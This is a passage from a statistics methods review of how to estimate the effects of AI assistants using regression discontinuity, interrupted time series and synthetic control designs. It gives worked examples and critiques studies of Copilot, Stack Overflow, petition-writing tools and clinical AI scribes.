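which draws one straight line through the eligible developers and another through the ineligible ones, using only those within 100 ranking points of the cut-off. The gap between the two lines where they meet the cut-off is β₁. Activity may rise or fall with rank on both sides without affecting the estimate.

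The method fails if people can move themselves across the cutoff. The secret formula makes that difficult here, and GitHub didn't tell developers that they had qualified. Manipulation usually leaves an unusually large number of people just past the cutoff, and the researchers found no such cluster. They also checked that developers' other characteristics did not jump at the cutoff.

The study found that free access shifted developers' work from project management toward coding. Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of their activity, from about 44%, and project management fell by 10 points, from about 40%. Project management here includes handling bug reports and reviewing other people's code. Eligible developers also worked with far fewer people and tried more new projects and programming languages. The changes were larger for developers with less experience or fewer followers.

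A fall in project management is plausible, but a fall of 10 percentage points is not. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only 6.1 points, from about 10%. Even if every one of those extra users had gone from spending all their activity on project management to spending none, the average would have fallen by only 6.1 points. Some of the other 10% may have used Copilot more because it was free. But to produce the whole fall, all 16% would have had to cut project management by about 62 points each, when the average developer spent only 40% of activity on it before.

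Something else may therefore have changed at the eligibility cutoff, or the jump may be partly chance. Chance is plausible because the weekly analysis seems to treat repeated observations of one person as independent evidence, which would make its margins of error too small. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly eligibility predicts Copilot use, is about 17 when each developer counts once and more than 400 when each week counts separately, although the developers are the same. Hoffmann and colleagues also found an effect in the same direction using difference-in-differences and matching similar developers, so the shift towards coding may well be real but much smaller.

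The study also covered only public work, and about 46% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity. GitHub helped fund the study, and two of its five researchers worked for GitHub and Microsoft.

More coding isn't necessarily an improvement either. Reviewing other people's changes counts as project management, and at the software company with the doubling target, work piled up at the review stage. A maintainer who writes more and reviews less may slow the project overall. The result also may not carry over to companies. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that open-source developers had reorganised their work around AI, while ordinary companies often changed little even when individuals became more productive.

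### Testing a claimed natural experiment

Suppose a bank gives an AI assistant to branches with at least 20 staff, then reports that branches just above the cutoff resolve 2% more complaints than those just below it. A reader can test this claim using only the bank's report.

The first check is who chose the cutoff of 20 staff and what they knew. If head office picked it so that a group of promising branches would qualify, the comparison is invalid. Branches may also have hired someone to qualify, so it is a warning sign if very few branches have 19 staff and a great many have 20. Another check is whether anything else begins at 20. If branches also get a deputy manager at that size, the comparison cannot separate the manager's effect from the assistant's.

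Dividing the overall gain at an eligibility cutoff by the change in assistant use there gives the implied gain for each extra user. If 60% of staff use the assistant above the cutoff and 20% below it, a 2% overall gain implies about 5% for each extra user, which is believable. If the figures are 24% and 20%, the same gain implies 50%, and something other than the assistant is probably responsible. A study that doesn't report both the overall gain and the change in use deserves suspicion.

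The bank should also run the comparison for the year before the assistant arrived, and for an outcome the assistant could not affect, such as faults in cash machines. The margin of error matters as much as the result. If the earlier year shows a difference of 1%, give or take 3%, that difference is not statistically significant, but the branches above the line could easily have had a 2% lead all along.

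Even if the claim passes all of this, it applies only to branches with about 20 staff. A manager deciding whether to equip a call centre of 400 people would need other evidence, preferably from rolling out access in random order.

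## Interrupted time series when everyone gets the assistant at once

Suppose the call-centre manager gives all 400 people the assistant on the same Monday. No similar staff are left without it to compare against, and comparing heavy users with light ones would bring back the selection problem. The centre's own past is the only remaining evidence of how it would have done without the assistant. An interrupted time series extends the trend from before the launch and counts any departure from it as the effect.

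Epidemiologists use the design for policies that reach a whole population at once. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) demonstrate it in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. From 59 months of hospital records, with 600 to 1,100 admissions for acute heart problems each month, they estimated that the ban cut admissions by 11%. The ban suits the design because it began on one day and the heart risk from other people's smoke fades quickly. An AI assistant usually suits it less well because, although a firm can switch on every licence in a day, its staff may take months to start using the tool and learn what it is good for.

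### Separating a jump from a change in slope

Take a support team that resolves 100 problems in month 1 and two more each month after that, so 122 in month 12. The assistant arrives in month 13, when the team resolves 130, and from then on the figure rises by three a month. The usual model, called segmented regression, fits one straight line before the launch and another after it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − 13)Dₜ + εₜ.

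Yₜ is the outcome in month t, and Dₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from month 13 onwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before the launch, β₂ is the jump at the launch, β₃ is the change in the trend, and ε is the remaining variation. For this team, β₁ is 2. The old trend would have reached 124 in month 13, so β₂ is 130 − 124 = 6, and β₃ is 3 − 2 = 1.

| Month | Projected without the assistant | Observed | Gap |
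|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 124 | 130 | 6 |
| 18 | 134 | 145 | 11 |
| 24 | 146 | 163 | 17 |

Over the twelve months from the launch, the gap averages 11.5 problems a month. A manager who compared the two years' averages would find a rise of 35.5, from 111 to 146.5, but the old trend would have produced 24 of that anyway.

A small difference in notation can reverse the apparent result. Lopez Bernal and colleagues multiply Dₜ by t instead of t − 13. The fitted lines are identical, but β₂ then measures the gap between the lines projected back to month 0, which is −7 for this team. A reader who mistook that for the jump would conclude that the assistant made the team's results worse at first. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* also uses t − 13, which makes β₂ equal to the jump.

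Analysts should decide before seeing the results whether they expect a jump, a change in slope or both. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing based on the data makes it more likely that random fluctuations will be mistaken for an effect. Slow uptake makes a change in slope more plausible than a jump, which fits the small rise around the date of the doubling email at the software company. Analysts can leave out the months in which people are still taking up the tool, or fit a separate line to them, as *Natural Experiments*, a review of methods in public health, suggests. A slope that comes from people still learning won't last, though. Extending the support team's extra problem a month to month 36 gives a gap of 29, which nobody has observed.

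### Noise, seasons and how much history is enough

Real figures scatter around their trend. Suppose the support team's monthly totals have a standard deviation of 4 around the line, so about two months in three land within 4 of it. With twelve earlier months, the 95% margin of error on the average gap of 11.5 is about 9. Most of that comes from the projection, because a small error in the slope causes a larger error the further the line extends. The projection alone is uncertain by about 5 problems in month 13 and about 12 in month 24. A second year of earlier data would cut the margin on the average gap from 9 to 5.

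There is no fixed minimum number of data points needed from before the launch. According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, the number depends on how noisy the data are, how large the effect is and how evenly the points fall on either side of the launch. Adding older data can make the estimate worse if the trend has changed. For example, a call centre's figures from 2020 may come from a time when its business was different.

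The margin of 9 also assumes that each month's deviation from the line is independent of the last, which is rarely quite true. A backlog or a flu outbreak that spoils one month often spoils the next. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and the simplest description of it, given in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, is

εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where ρ is the share of last month's deviation that carries over and wₜ is fresh noise. If ρ is 0.5 for the support team, the true margin is more than 12, and a gain of 11.5 is no longer distinguishable from zero. An analyst who ignored the correlation would still report 9 and call the gain significant. Standard software can correct the margin, and adjusting for the season often removes much of the correlation.

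Seasons can also bias the estimate itself. If the team launched in September and stopped measuring in December, a yearly rush before Christmas would look like an effect of the assistant. Adding a term for each calendar month deals with this, but it requires at least two years of data from before the launch, because one year isn't enough to tell a seasonal rise from a trend. In the smoking study, allowing for seasons and for extra variation in the counts left the estimated fall at about 11% but widened its 95% interval from 8–14% to 5–16%.

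### Trends that would have bent anyway

The projected line is correct only if the old trend would have continued. If the support team's earlier growth came from new staff learning the job and would have levelled off at 124 in month 13, the assistant's average effect is 22.5. If instead a simpler product would have raised growth to three a month without the assistant, the effect is 6. As with parallel trends, no amount of earlier data can show which scenario is right.

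Large events can distort the estimated effect of a launch. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* evaluates a hospital's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software is not an AI assistant in the sense used here. The average cost per patient was already falling by €129 a quarter before the software arrived. It dropped by a further €1,550 at launch, a borderline statistically significant result, then jumped by €5,128 when COVID-19 struck. Without a separate term for the pandemic, the software would have appeared to raise costs.

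Analysts must also choose how many changes in trend the model allows. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted new packages (reusable pieces of software) in four public registries over more than ten years to test whether growth changed after ChatGPT's release and again after February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code. For Packagist, the registry for the programming language PHP, a model with only the first date shows growth speeding up after ChatGPT by roughly 12 percentage points a year. Adding the second date turns this into a slowdown of about 6 points, and both results are statistically significant. The first model's estimate for ChatGPT included growth that came more than two years later.

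The evidence for the second bend is stronger, since growth sped up in all four registries at every break date Malo and colleagues tried within six months of February 2025. But the best-fitting date was August 2024 for one registry, May 2025 for another and August 2025 for the other two. August 2024 and August 2025 were the earliest and latest dates they tried, so the best dates for those three registries could lie outside the tested range. The researchers acknowledge that spam, new registry rules or a growing number of developers could also explain some of the rise.

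A placebo test with false launch dates is also useful. Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, tested 175 language features in 451 million headlines and links. The trend in 91 of them changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, but also after the dates of earlier models that could hardly have affected the news. One of these models, DeepMind's Gopher, never had a public website. Only 13 features changed after ChatGPT or Copilot and passed the placebo test. Testing 175 features at the usual 5% level would produce about nine false positives for each launch date, so 13 is weak evidence of any effect. Brogly and McElroy did not correct for autocorrelation, which probably explains many of the false results. The large number of headlines doesn't help much, because the analysis used daily averages and so had only 708 data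 points.

### Adding a series the assistant could not affect

The best protection against mistaking outside events for the assistant's effect is a second series that faces the same events without the assistant. If growth at a sister office without the assistant also rises from two problems a month to three in month 13, the extra slope probably has another cause, and only the jump of 6 remains as a possible effect of the assistant. Analysts can fit the same regression to the difference between the two offices, which combines this design with difference-in-differences.

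A firm with no second office can use an outcome that the assistant can't affect as a comparison. If the assistant works only in written chats, for example, the firm can check whether phone calls also became quicker. This comparison is valid only if the same outside events affect both outcomes and the assistant has no effect on phone calls. If the assistant frees staff from chats to answer calls, the phone figures will improve too, and subtracting that improvement will hide part of the benefit.

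In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that drafts petitions, launching it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia, so Australia provides a second series for comparison. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weeks of data from before the tool and left out 26 weeks in which the company was testing it on some users. Compared with Australia, the typical petition in the other three countries became 54 words longer, a rise of 49%. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to 1.3), so a large improvement is unlikely. People in all four countries could also use ChatGPT to write petitions, but the comparison with Australia removes any effect this had on all of them alike.

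The untreated people can work at the same company as the treated ones. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft engineers who began using coding agents in the same week of January 2026. It estimates what their output would have been without the agents, using data from 461 earlier days and ten series averaged from engineers who never used them. This removes the effect of company-wide changes, but not of whatever led those particular engineers to start that week.

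### Studies outside clinical note-taking

Few studies outside clinical note-taking apply this design to AI assistants, and those that do are mostly weak evidence of whether an assistant improved anyone's work. The best data come from public websites, where ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 provides a single interruption date. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the most studied.

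Questions on Stack Overflow were already declining, falling 36.7% between 2017 and 2022 by Malo and colleagues' count. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) therefore compares the site's weekly posts from January 2016 to June 2023 with those on four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to replace: its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to these sites. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) finds no similar fall in questions seeking information on Reddit and rules out a drop of more than 3.4%. A general loss of interest in asking strangers for help therefore probably doesn't explain Stack Overflow's decline. These results don't show whether programmers got better answers from ChatGPT.

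Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, come closer to measuring an outcome by tracking which answers askers accepted, using weekly data from one year on either side of the release. Users who had mainly asked questions began posting more answers, up 0.175 per user from a starting level of 1.10, but the share that askers accepted fell at once by 2 percentage points. Users who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, and the share accepted rose by about 2 percentage points.

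These jumps have at least two other possible explanations. First, most of the question-askers who had also posted answers before the release stopped doing so afterwards. Those who continued answered about as often as before, so the average rose partly because the less active people had stopped answering. Second, Kim and colleagues sorted users by their behaviour in the year before ChatGPT. Some people land in the "mainly asks" group because of one unusual year, and would have answered more the next year anyway. That shift would appear exactly at the release, because the sorting period ended there. The researchers got similar results with other thresholds for the groups, but changing the thresholds would not remove the problem. Repeating the analysis with a false release date a year earlier would test for it.

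A longer series shows a change in slope. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to sort Stack Overflow questions by difficulty over 260 weeks, including three years after ChatGPT's release. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. On the most common topics, the trend in the share of advanced questions steepened by 0.26 percentage points a week. Gradual change fits the slow spread of ChatGPT, and an earlier period showed no similar shift in topics. However, the share of advanced questions can rise while their number falls, if basic ones decline faster. By September 2026 the site received only 986 questions a month, less than 1% of its 2022 level, so it must have been getting fewer advanced questions too.

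The evidence from inside organisations is thinner. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant that the Chinese technology company Tencent launched in September 2025 to answer employees' questions about its data systems. Its developers had monthly counts of support tickets from March 2024 to January 2026, covering 18 months before the launch and five from the launch month on. They report that the assistant cut tickets by about 20.8% after accounting for growth, but give no model, margin of error or comparison series. They put growth at 24.1% from 2024 to 2025. If that figure compares all twelve months of 2025 with the ten recorded in 2024, the two extra months alone would produce a 20% rise, and the estimated reduction would be too large. The five later months also all fall in autumn and winter.

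*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports that a Brazilian health department's control office took an average of 14.7 days to process a case in 2024, when it was using AI, down from 17.9 days in 2023. Two yearly averages can't show whether processing times were already falling. The office also handled 9.8% fewer cases in 2024, which could have shortened processing times even without AI.

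An official start date can mislead if people were already using AI before it. In a programming course described in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026), instructors first allowed AI in autumn 2025. Posts on the course's help forum had already fallen from 1.7 per student in spring 2024 to 0.7 in spring 2025, presumably because students were using chatbots without permission. An analyst who took autumn 2025 as the start would find forum posts almost unchanged and office-hour visits up from 2.4 to 3.1 per student. The course also began allowing retakes that term, which may explain the extra visits, and its instructors make no causal claim.

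*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where AI could do much of the assessed work with courses where it could do less. The first group gave more As and Bs after ChatGPT's release, but whether the increase can be attributed to ChatGPT depends on how the researchers assume grades would have recovered from COVID-19. Courses were returning to their pre-pandemic forms of assessment at the same time, so grades could have changed even if no student had used ChatGPT.

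## Synthetic controls built from places without the assistant

Corpus and colleagues could use Australia as a comparison because its petitions had followed much the same trends as those in the United States, Britain and Canada. Often no single untreated place matches that well. A firm that gives an assistant to one office may have three others, one small and growing, one steady and one in decline. A synthetic control is a weighted average of the three, chosen to match the treated office's past outcomes. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, in a study of the economic effects of terrorism in Spain.

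### Choosing the weights

Suppose the figures below are cases closed per person per week, and office T gets the assistant at the start of period 3.

| Office | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (gets the assistant) | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| X | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Z | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Economists call the untreated offices donors. The analyst looks for weights x, y and z, none of them negative, that reproduce office T's two earlier figures:

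10x + 30y + 50z = 20

14x + 30y + 40z = 22

x + y + z = 1.

The only solution gives X and Y a weight of one half each and Z a weight of zero. The weighted average for period 3 is ½ × 18 + ½ × 30 = 24 closed cases. Office T closed 27, so the estimated effect is 3 additional closed cases.

A difference-in-differences against the plain average of the three donors gives a much larger estimate. Office T rose by 6, from an average of 21 in the first two periods to 27, while the donors fell by 3, from 29 to 26, so the estimate is 6 − (−3) = 9. Most of the excess comes from office Z, which declined steeply. Office T had shown no sign of a similar decline.

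In general, if wⱼ is the weight on donor j and Y₁ₜ is the treated place's outcome in period t, the estimated effect in that period is

Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ.

Weights that are never negative and add up to one keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors' outcomes. They also tend to be zero for most donors, so a reader can see what the comparison consists of. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates this with German reunification in 1990. The synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands, and the other 11 countries in the pool have zero weight. Its income per person in the 1980s was $15,802, against $15,809 for the real West Germany and $13,669 for the plain average of all 16 countries. An ordinary regression on the same data gave Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain negative weights, which are hard to interpret.

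Real applications usually match on more than past outcomes. For an office, the analyst might add the staff's experience and the mix of cases. The outcomes should also be rates rather than totals, since no average of small offices' totals can equal a large office's total.

Sometimes no set of weights can reproduce the treated place's past outcomes. If office T had closed 60 cases a week, more than any donor, every possible blend would fall short. This could easily happen with AI assistants, because strong performers often adopt first, as they did at the software company with the doubling target. Abadie advises against using the method in such cases. Measuring each place's outcome relative to its own earlier average can partly fix the problem, because it removes fixed differences in level.

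### Placebo tests and overfitting

With only one treated office, the usual ways of calculating margins of error don't work well. Abadie and co-authors instead use placebo inference. The analyst pretends that each donor office in turn got the assistant, builds a synthetic control from all the other offices, and measures the gap after the launch date. If offices that never had the assistant show gaps as large as the treated office's, the estimate is probably noise.

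Some donors are hard to match even before the launch, so a large gap afterwards means little for them. The analyst therefore divides the typical gap after the launch by the typical gap before it (technically, the square root of the average squared gap). In the example, this gives:

| Office | Typical gap before | Gap after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (really treated) | 0 | 3.0 | Infinite |
| X (placebo) | 9.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
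| Y (placebo) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Z (placebo) | 15.8 | 0 | 0 |

The p-value is the share of all offices, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated office's. Here that is one in four, or 0.25, the lowest value possible with three donors however well the assistant works. Reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least 19 donors. The calculation is a true randomisation test only if the treated office was chosen at random. Otherwise it shows how unusual the gap is among the places available for comparison.

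Three donors can often match two earlier figures exactly, so Office T's infinite ratio is less impressive than it looks. Suppose one of T's 22 cases in period 2 was luck, and its normal figure would have been 21. The weights that fit 20 and 21 exactly are two-thirds X and one-sixth each of Y and Z, which give a counterfactual of 22 and an effect of 5 instead of 3. The fit is perfect either way, so it doesn't show that one lucky case has changed the estimate by two.

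A synthetic control is overfitted when its weights reproduce chance variation that won't recur. Abadie explains that the risk rises with the noise in the outcome and the number of donors, and falls as the earlier history gets longer, if the fit stays good. A placebo test needs many donors, so an analyst with only a few periods of data can't have enough donors for the test and few enough to avoid overfitting. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) includes preventing overfitting among its principles for using the method.

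To check a synthetic control, the analyst can backdate the launch, choose the weights using only the early part of the history, and see whether the blend predicts the rest. When Abadie moved German reunification back to 1980, the synthetic country still followed the real one until about 1990, when the gap opened. The analyst can also leave out one contributing donor at a time. Without Y, the best blend for office T is 73% X and 27% Z, which misses the earlier figures by about one case and gives an effect of 5.8. Without X, no blend matches the earlier figures closely. Dropping Y moves the estimate from 3 to 5.8, so it is too unstable to base a budget on.

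### Donors that use AI too

The donors are supposed to show what happens without the assistant. If their staff use one anyway, the blend includes some of the benefit and the estimate becomes

effect on the treated place − Σ wⱼ × (effect on donor j).

Suppose office X has a weight of ½ in the synthetic control for office T. X's staff began using a public chatbot in period 3, and it accounts for 4 of the 18 cases they closed. Without the chatbot, X would have closed 14 cases, the synthetic control would have closed 22, and the estimated effect on T would be 5. An analyst who doesn't know about the chatbot gets 5 − ½ × 4 = 3. If X's staff had started using it earlier, during the periods used to set the weights, it would also have changed the weights, and the error could go in either direction.

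Abadie recommends excluding any donor that adopts something similar to the treatment. But excluding X leaves no usable blend for office T, so the analyst has to choose between a contaminated comparison and none. Contamination is easier to investigate when only a few donors have any weight. Here the analyst only has to find out how much AI the staff of X and Y use, because Z has no weight.

### Combining the method with difference-in-differences

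Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine the two methods. They choose weights for the donors, as in a synthetic control, but allow a constant gap between the blend and the treated place. The two lines have to be parallel before the launch and do not have to coincide. A penalty for concentrated weights spreads them over more donors. They also give weights to the earlier periods, favouring those that best predict the donors' later outcomes. The last step is a difference-in-differences using both sets of weights:

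effect = (treated after − Σ λₜ × treated in period t) − Σ ωⱼ × (donor j after − Σ λₜ × donor j in period t),

where λₜ is the weight on earlier period t, ωⱼ is the weight on donor j, and "after" is the average outcome since the launch.

In the office example, period 2 predicts the donors' results in period 3 better than period 1 does, so it gets all the weight. Office T rises by 5, from 22 in period 2 to 27 in period 3, while the plain average of the donors falls by 2, so the estimate drops from 9 to 7. If the donors are also weighted, half X and half Y, their average rises by 2 and the estimate drops to 3. The penalty would pull the weights back towards equal shares, so the actual estimate would lie between 3 and 7.

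Arkhangelsky and colleagues tested the method on California's 1989 rise in cigarette taxes, with 38 other states as donors. In their 2020 draft, the estimated fall in annual sales was 27.4 packs per person with difference-in-differences (standard error 16.4), 19.8 with the synthetic control (7.7) and 13.4 with the combined method (7.6). They argue that the combined estimate is often more credible when it differs from the synthetic control. Nobody knows the true figure for California, so the example is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that any one method is right.

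### The petition tool, with two more countries

Change.org also withheld its writing tool from India and New Zealand. Corpus and colleagues left both countries out of their difference-in-differences because their earlier trends didn't match those of the treated countries. A synthetic control doesn't need each donor to have a parallel trend, so they could combine Australia, India and New Zealand. They built separate synthetic controls for the United States, Canada and Britain, matching on the outcome 4, 8 and 12 weeks earlier and on four other measures, such as the share of writers who were new to the site.

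| Measure | Before the tool | Difference-in-differences, Australia only | Treated countries against their synthetic controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words | Higher |
| School grade needed to read the text | 8 | +1.5 | Higher |
| Variety of vocabulary (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.05 | Higher |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points (not significant) | Lower |
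| Petitions with ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | Lower |

Corpus and colleagues plot the synthetic controls but don't give a single summary estimate for each measure. They describe the effects as similar in size to the main ones. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of Australia, but three donors are too few for a convincing placebo test. Corpus and colleagues also ran the difference-in-differences with a false launch date in October 2022 and found no significant effects.

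The fall in signatures is less certain than the table suggests. It is statistically significant if the 18 months of data count as the independent observations (p = 0.001), but not if the four countries do (p = 0.07). Corpus and colleagues consider four countries too few for the second calculation to be reliable. There is good evidence that the tool didn't help petitions gain support, but weaker evidence that it hurt them.

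Petitions were better written after the launch, but their outcomes did not improve. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions from both periods on a five-point scale, and average writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 and persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may have polished the wording without adding substance, that readers may have distrusted text that sounded like AI, or that writers may have felt less attached to petitions they hadn't written and shared them less. The study didn't test these explanations, though the last is plausible because petitions get most of their support from people the writer reaches elsewhere.

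The results for people who wrote two petitions are only weak evidence that the tool did harm. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, the share of petitions that received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share also fell somewhat among people who never had the tool, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

Australians also used AI to write petitions. In the last week of the comparison, a classifier that Corpus and colleagues built flagged 27.7% of Australian petitions as AI-written, compared with 67.9% in the countries with the tool. Because the classifier had also flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the true Australian share was probably about a fifth. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding a built-in tool for people who could already use a chatbot, which is smaller than the effect of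 AI writing as a whole.

### ChatGPT availability and activity on GitHub

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it left out some countries. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compared 120 countries that had access from the start with 27 that did not, using quarterly GitHub data from 2020 onwards. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the first year or so of a much weaker chatbot, but it applies all three methods to the same data. A push is an upload of code. The figures are estimated increases per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets.

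| Outcome | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 742 | 899 (147) | 595 (437) | 646 (146) |
| Repositories | 1,098 | 1,657 (342) | 465 (621) | 205 (134) |
| Developer accounts | 527 | 579 (109) | 14 (204) | 52 (46) |

Difference-in-differences implies that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developer accounts. That effect almost disappears with the other two methods, which suggests that most of it came from pre-existing differences between the two groups of countries. Measuring growth in accounts rather than in percentages could explain much of the estimated effect, because the same percentage growth adds more accounts in a country that starts with more.

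Only the increase in pushes remains significant with the combined method, and it is too large to believe. Pushes rose by 646 on a baseline of 742, or 87%. Even if countries with access started well above that baseline, the rise would be far larger than the 6.4% fall in output that Bonabi and colleagues found when Italy blocked ChatGPT. People in blocked countries who got around the restrictions can't explain such a large estimate, because their use would have made it smaller.

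A more likely explanation is that the blocked countries differed in ways that changed over the same period. They included China and Russia, and Russia went to war in 2022. Weights based on earlier trends can't correct for a war, sanctions or a new internet policy whose effects grew around the time ChatGPT appeared. They also can't make the blocked countries resemble an open one if none of them had a similar software industry. Quispe and Grijalba also left out Hong Kong because its number of pushes was atypically high, and a few unusual places can dominate national counts.

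The results by programming language show what may happen when the fit is poor. For R, a language for statistics, the synthetic control estimates an increase of 3.2 developers per 100,000 people, nearly 13 times the baseline of 0.25. The combined method estimates an increase of 0.37. The synthetic control was probably at a different level from the treated countries all along, so its estimate includes that gap, which the combined method subtracts.

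The study period is also unclear. Quispe and Grijalba describe 13 quarters of data ending in early 2023, which would give 1,911 observations for 147 countries, but their main results use 2,352 observations, or 16 quarters. The estimates may therefore include most of 2023, when ChatGPT gained a stronger model.

### Why clean donors are getting scarcer

Some Australian petitions already involved AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and by spring 2026 few developers at the software company with the doubling target still worked without it. Offices, firms and countries that don't use AI are now unusual, and the reasons they don't, such as a government block, poor internet access or a management that distrusts the technology, may also affect their output. An analyst therefore has to choose between donors that don't use AI but differ from the treated unit and similar donors that do use it. The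 similar donors will usually produce the better fit before the launch, so a good fit is no evidence that the donors don't use AI.

Contamination also distorts comparisons over time. If an assistant raises output by 20% and nobody in the donor offices has one, a good synthetic control estimates a 20% gain. If half the donors' staff later use equally good tools and gain as much, the estimate falls to about 9% (1.20 ÷ 1.10), and once everyone uses them it falls to zero. Shrinking estimates could therefore mean that assistants had become less useful, or only that more of the donors' staff had started using them.

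Partly contaminated donors are still useful for answering a narrower question. A firm deciding whether to pay for licences wants to know what they add to the free chatbots its staff already use, so offices where people use those chatbots are the right comparison. As in a staggered rollout, the firm needs usage logs for the comparison offices too. Abadie notes that the donor weights depend only on data from before the intervention, so an analyst can calculate and publish them before seeing any results, and can't then pick the weights that make the assistant look best.

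## AI note-taking in medicine studied with several designs

Researchers cannot prove that parallel trends held or that a synthetic control would have kept following the treated office, so it helps to see whether different designs agree about the same kind of assistant. Medicine offers the best chance to do this. Since 2023, many hospitals and clinics have adopted ambient AI scribes, which record clinician-patient conversations and draft clinical notes for the clinician to correct and sign. Unlike dictation software, which only turns speech into text, a scribe also interprets the conversation, so it can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out.

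Researchers have studied AI scribes with simulations, cohort comparisons, staggered rollouts and randomised trials. Most measured time using the electronic health record, which logs how long a clinician actively works on a note.

### Physicians who chose which visits to record

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026. The 100 physicians decided at each visit whether to use the scribe, and used it in 18.2% of visits. During their shifts, they spent an average of 173 seconds documenting each visit where they used the scribe, compared with 254 seconds for each of the others.

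The recorded visits were easier in some respects. The patients were younger and had urgent cases less often, and 30% of them saw the physician by video, compared with 10% of patients in the other visits. Preiksaitis and colleagues adjusted for age, urgency, number of diagnoses and area of the department. They also gave each physician a separate baseline, because differences between physicians accounted for 39% of the variation in documentation time. After adjustment, the gap was 73 seconds (95% interval 64 to 81), or 28%.

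No adjustment can cover what the record doesn't show. A physician may switch the scribe on for a patient who tells a clear story, and that visit would have been quick to write up anyway. The researchers looked for this with negative control outcomes, which are outcomes that the scribe should not affect but that the suspected bias would. If S is how much easier the recorded visits were, then

estimated effect on documentation = true effect + a × S

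estimated effect on the control outcome = b × S,

where a and b measure how strongly an easier visit shortens each activity. The four control outcomes were time spent entering orders, time spent on the inbox during and after the shift, and time spent reviewing charts after it. The recorded visits differed little on these measures, so b × S was small. This makes it unlikely that physicians simply saved the scribe for minor complaints, since those also need fewer orders. But a patient with a clear story may need as many tests as anyone else. For that kind of ease, b is zero, and the control outcomes would miss the bias.

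The second check was a placebo permutation test, in which the researchers shuffled the "scribe used" labels among each physician's own visits 200 times and repeated the analysis each time. If a physician recorded 30 visits out of 100, each shuffle marked 30 of the 100 at random. The average placebo effect was −0.8 seconds, so the 73-second effect was not due to chance. It was also not due to fast writers using the scribe more often, because every shuffle kept each physician's share of recorded visits the same.

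The placebo test cannot detect whether physicians used the scribe for easier visits, though Preiksaitis and colleagues also take its result as evidence against confounding more generally. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the label and the type of visit, so the placebo average would be close to zero whether the 73-second difference came from the scribe or from the choice of patients. The researchers call their result an association, not a causal effect.

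Documentation after the shift rose by 9 seconds a visit, and total time in the record fell by only 57 seconds. The researchers estimate a saving of about 24 minutes per shift if a physician uses the scribe for all 20 patients. At the actual rate of use, the saving would be 0.182 × 20 × 73 seconds, or a little over 4 minutes.

### Defining exposure note by note

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers an emergency network whose adoption of an AI scribe could have suited a staggered-rollout design. Inova Health System in Virginia gave 31 clinicians early access in a pilot and an early expansion from May 2024, then opened the scribe to all 14 of its emergency departments in March 2025. By June 2025, 166 of the 329 clinicians had used it.

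For their main analysis, Kashiouris and colleagues classified each note as AI-assisted or conventional, regardless of when its author got access to the scribe. Every clinician who used the scribe wrote both kinds, and the median user had its help with 16% of notes. Comparing clinicians' AI-assisted notes with their own conventional ones controls for differences between clinicians but not between patients. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have avoided the scribe when a conversation was fragmented or multilingual, or when the patient was intoxicated.

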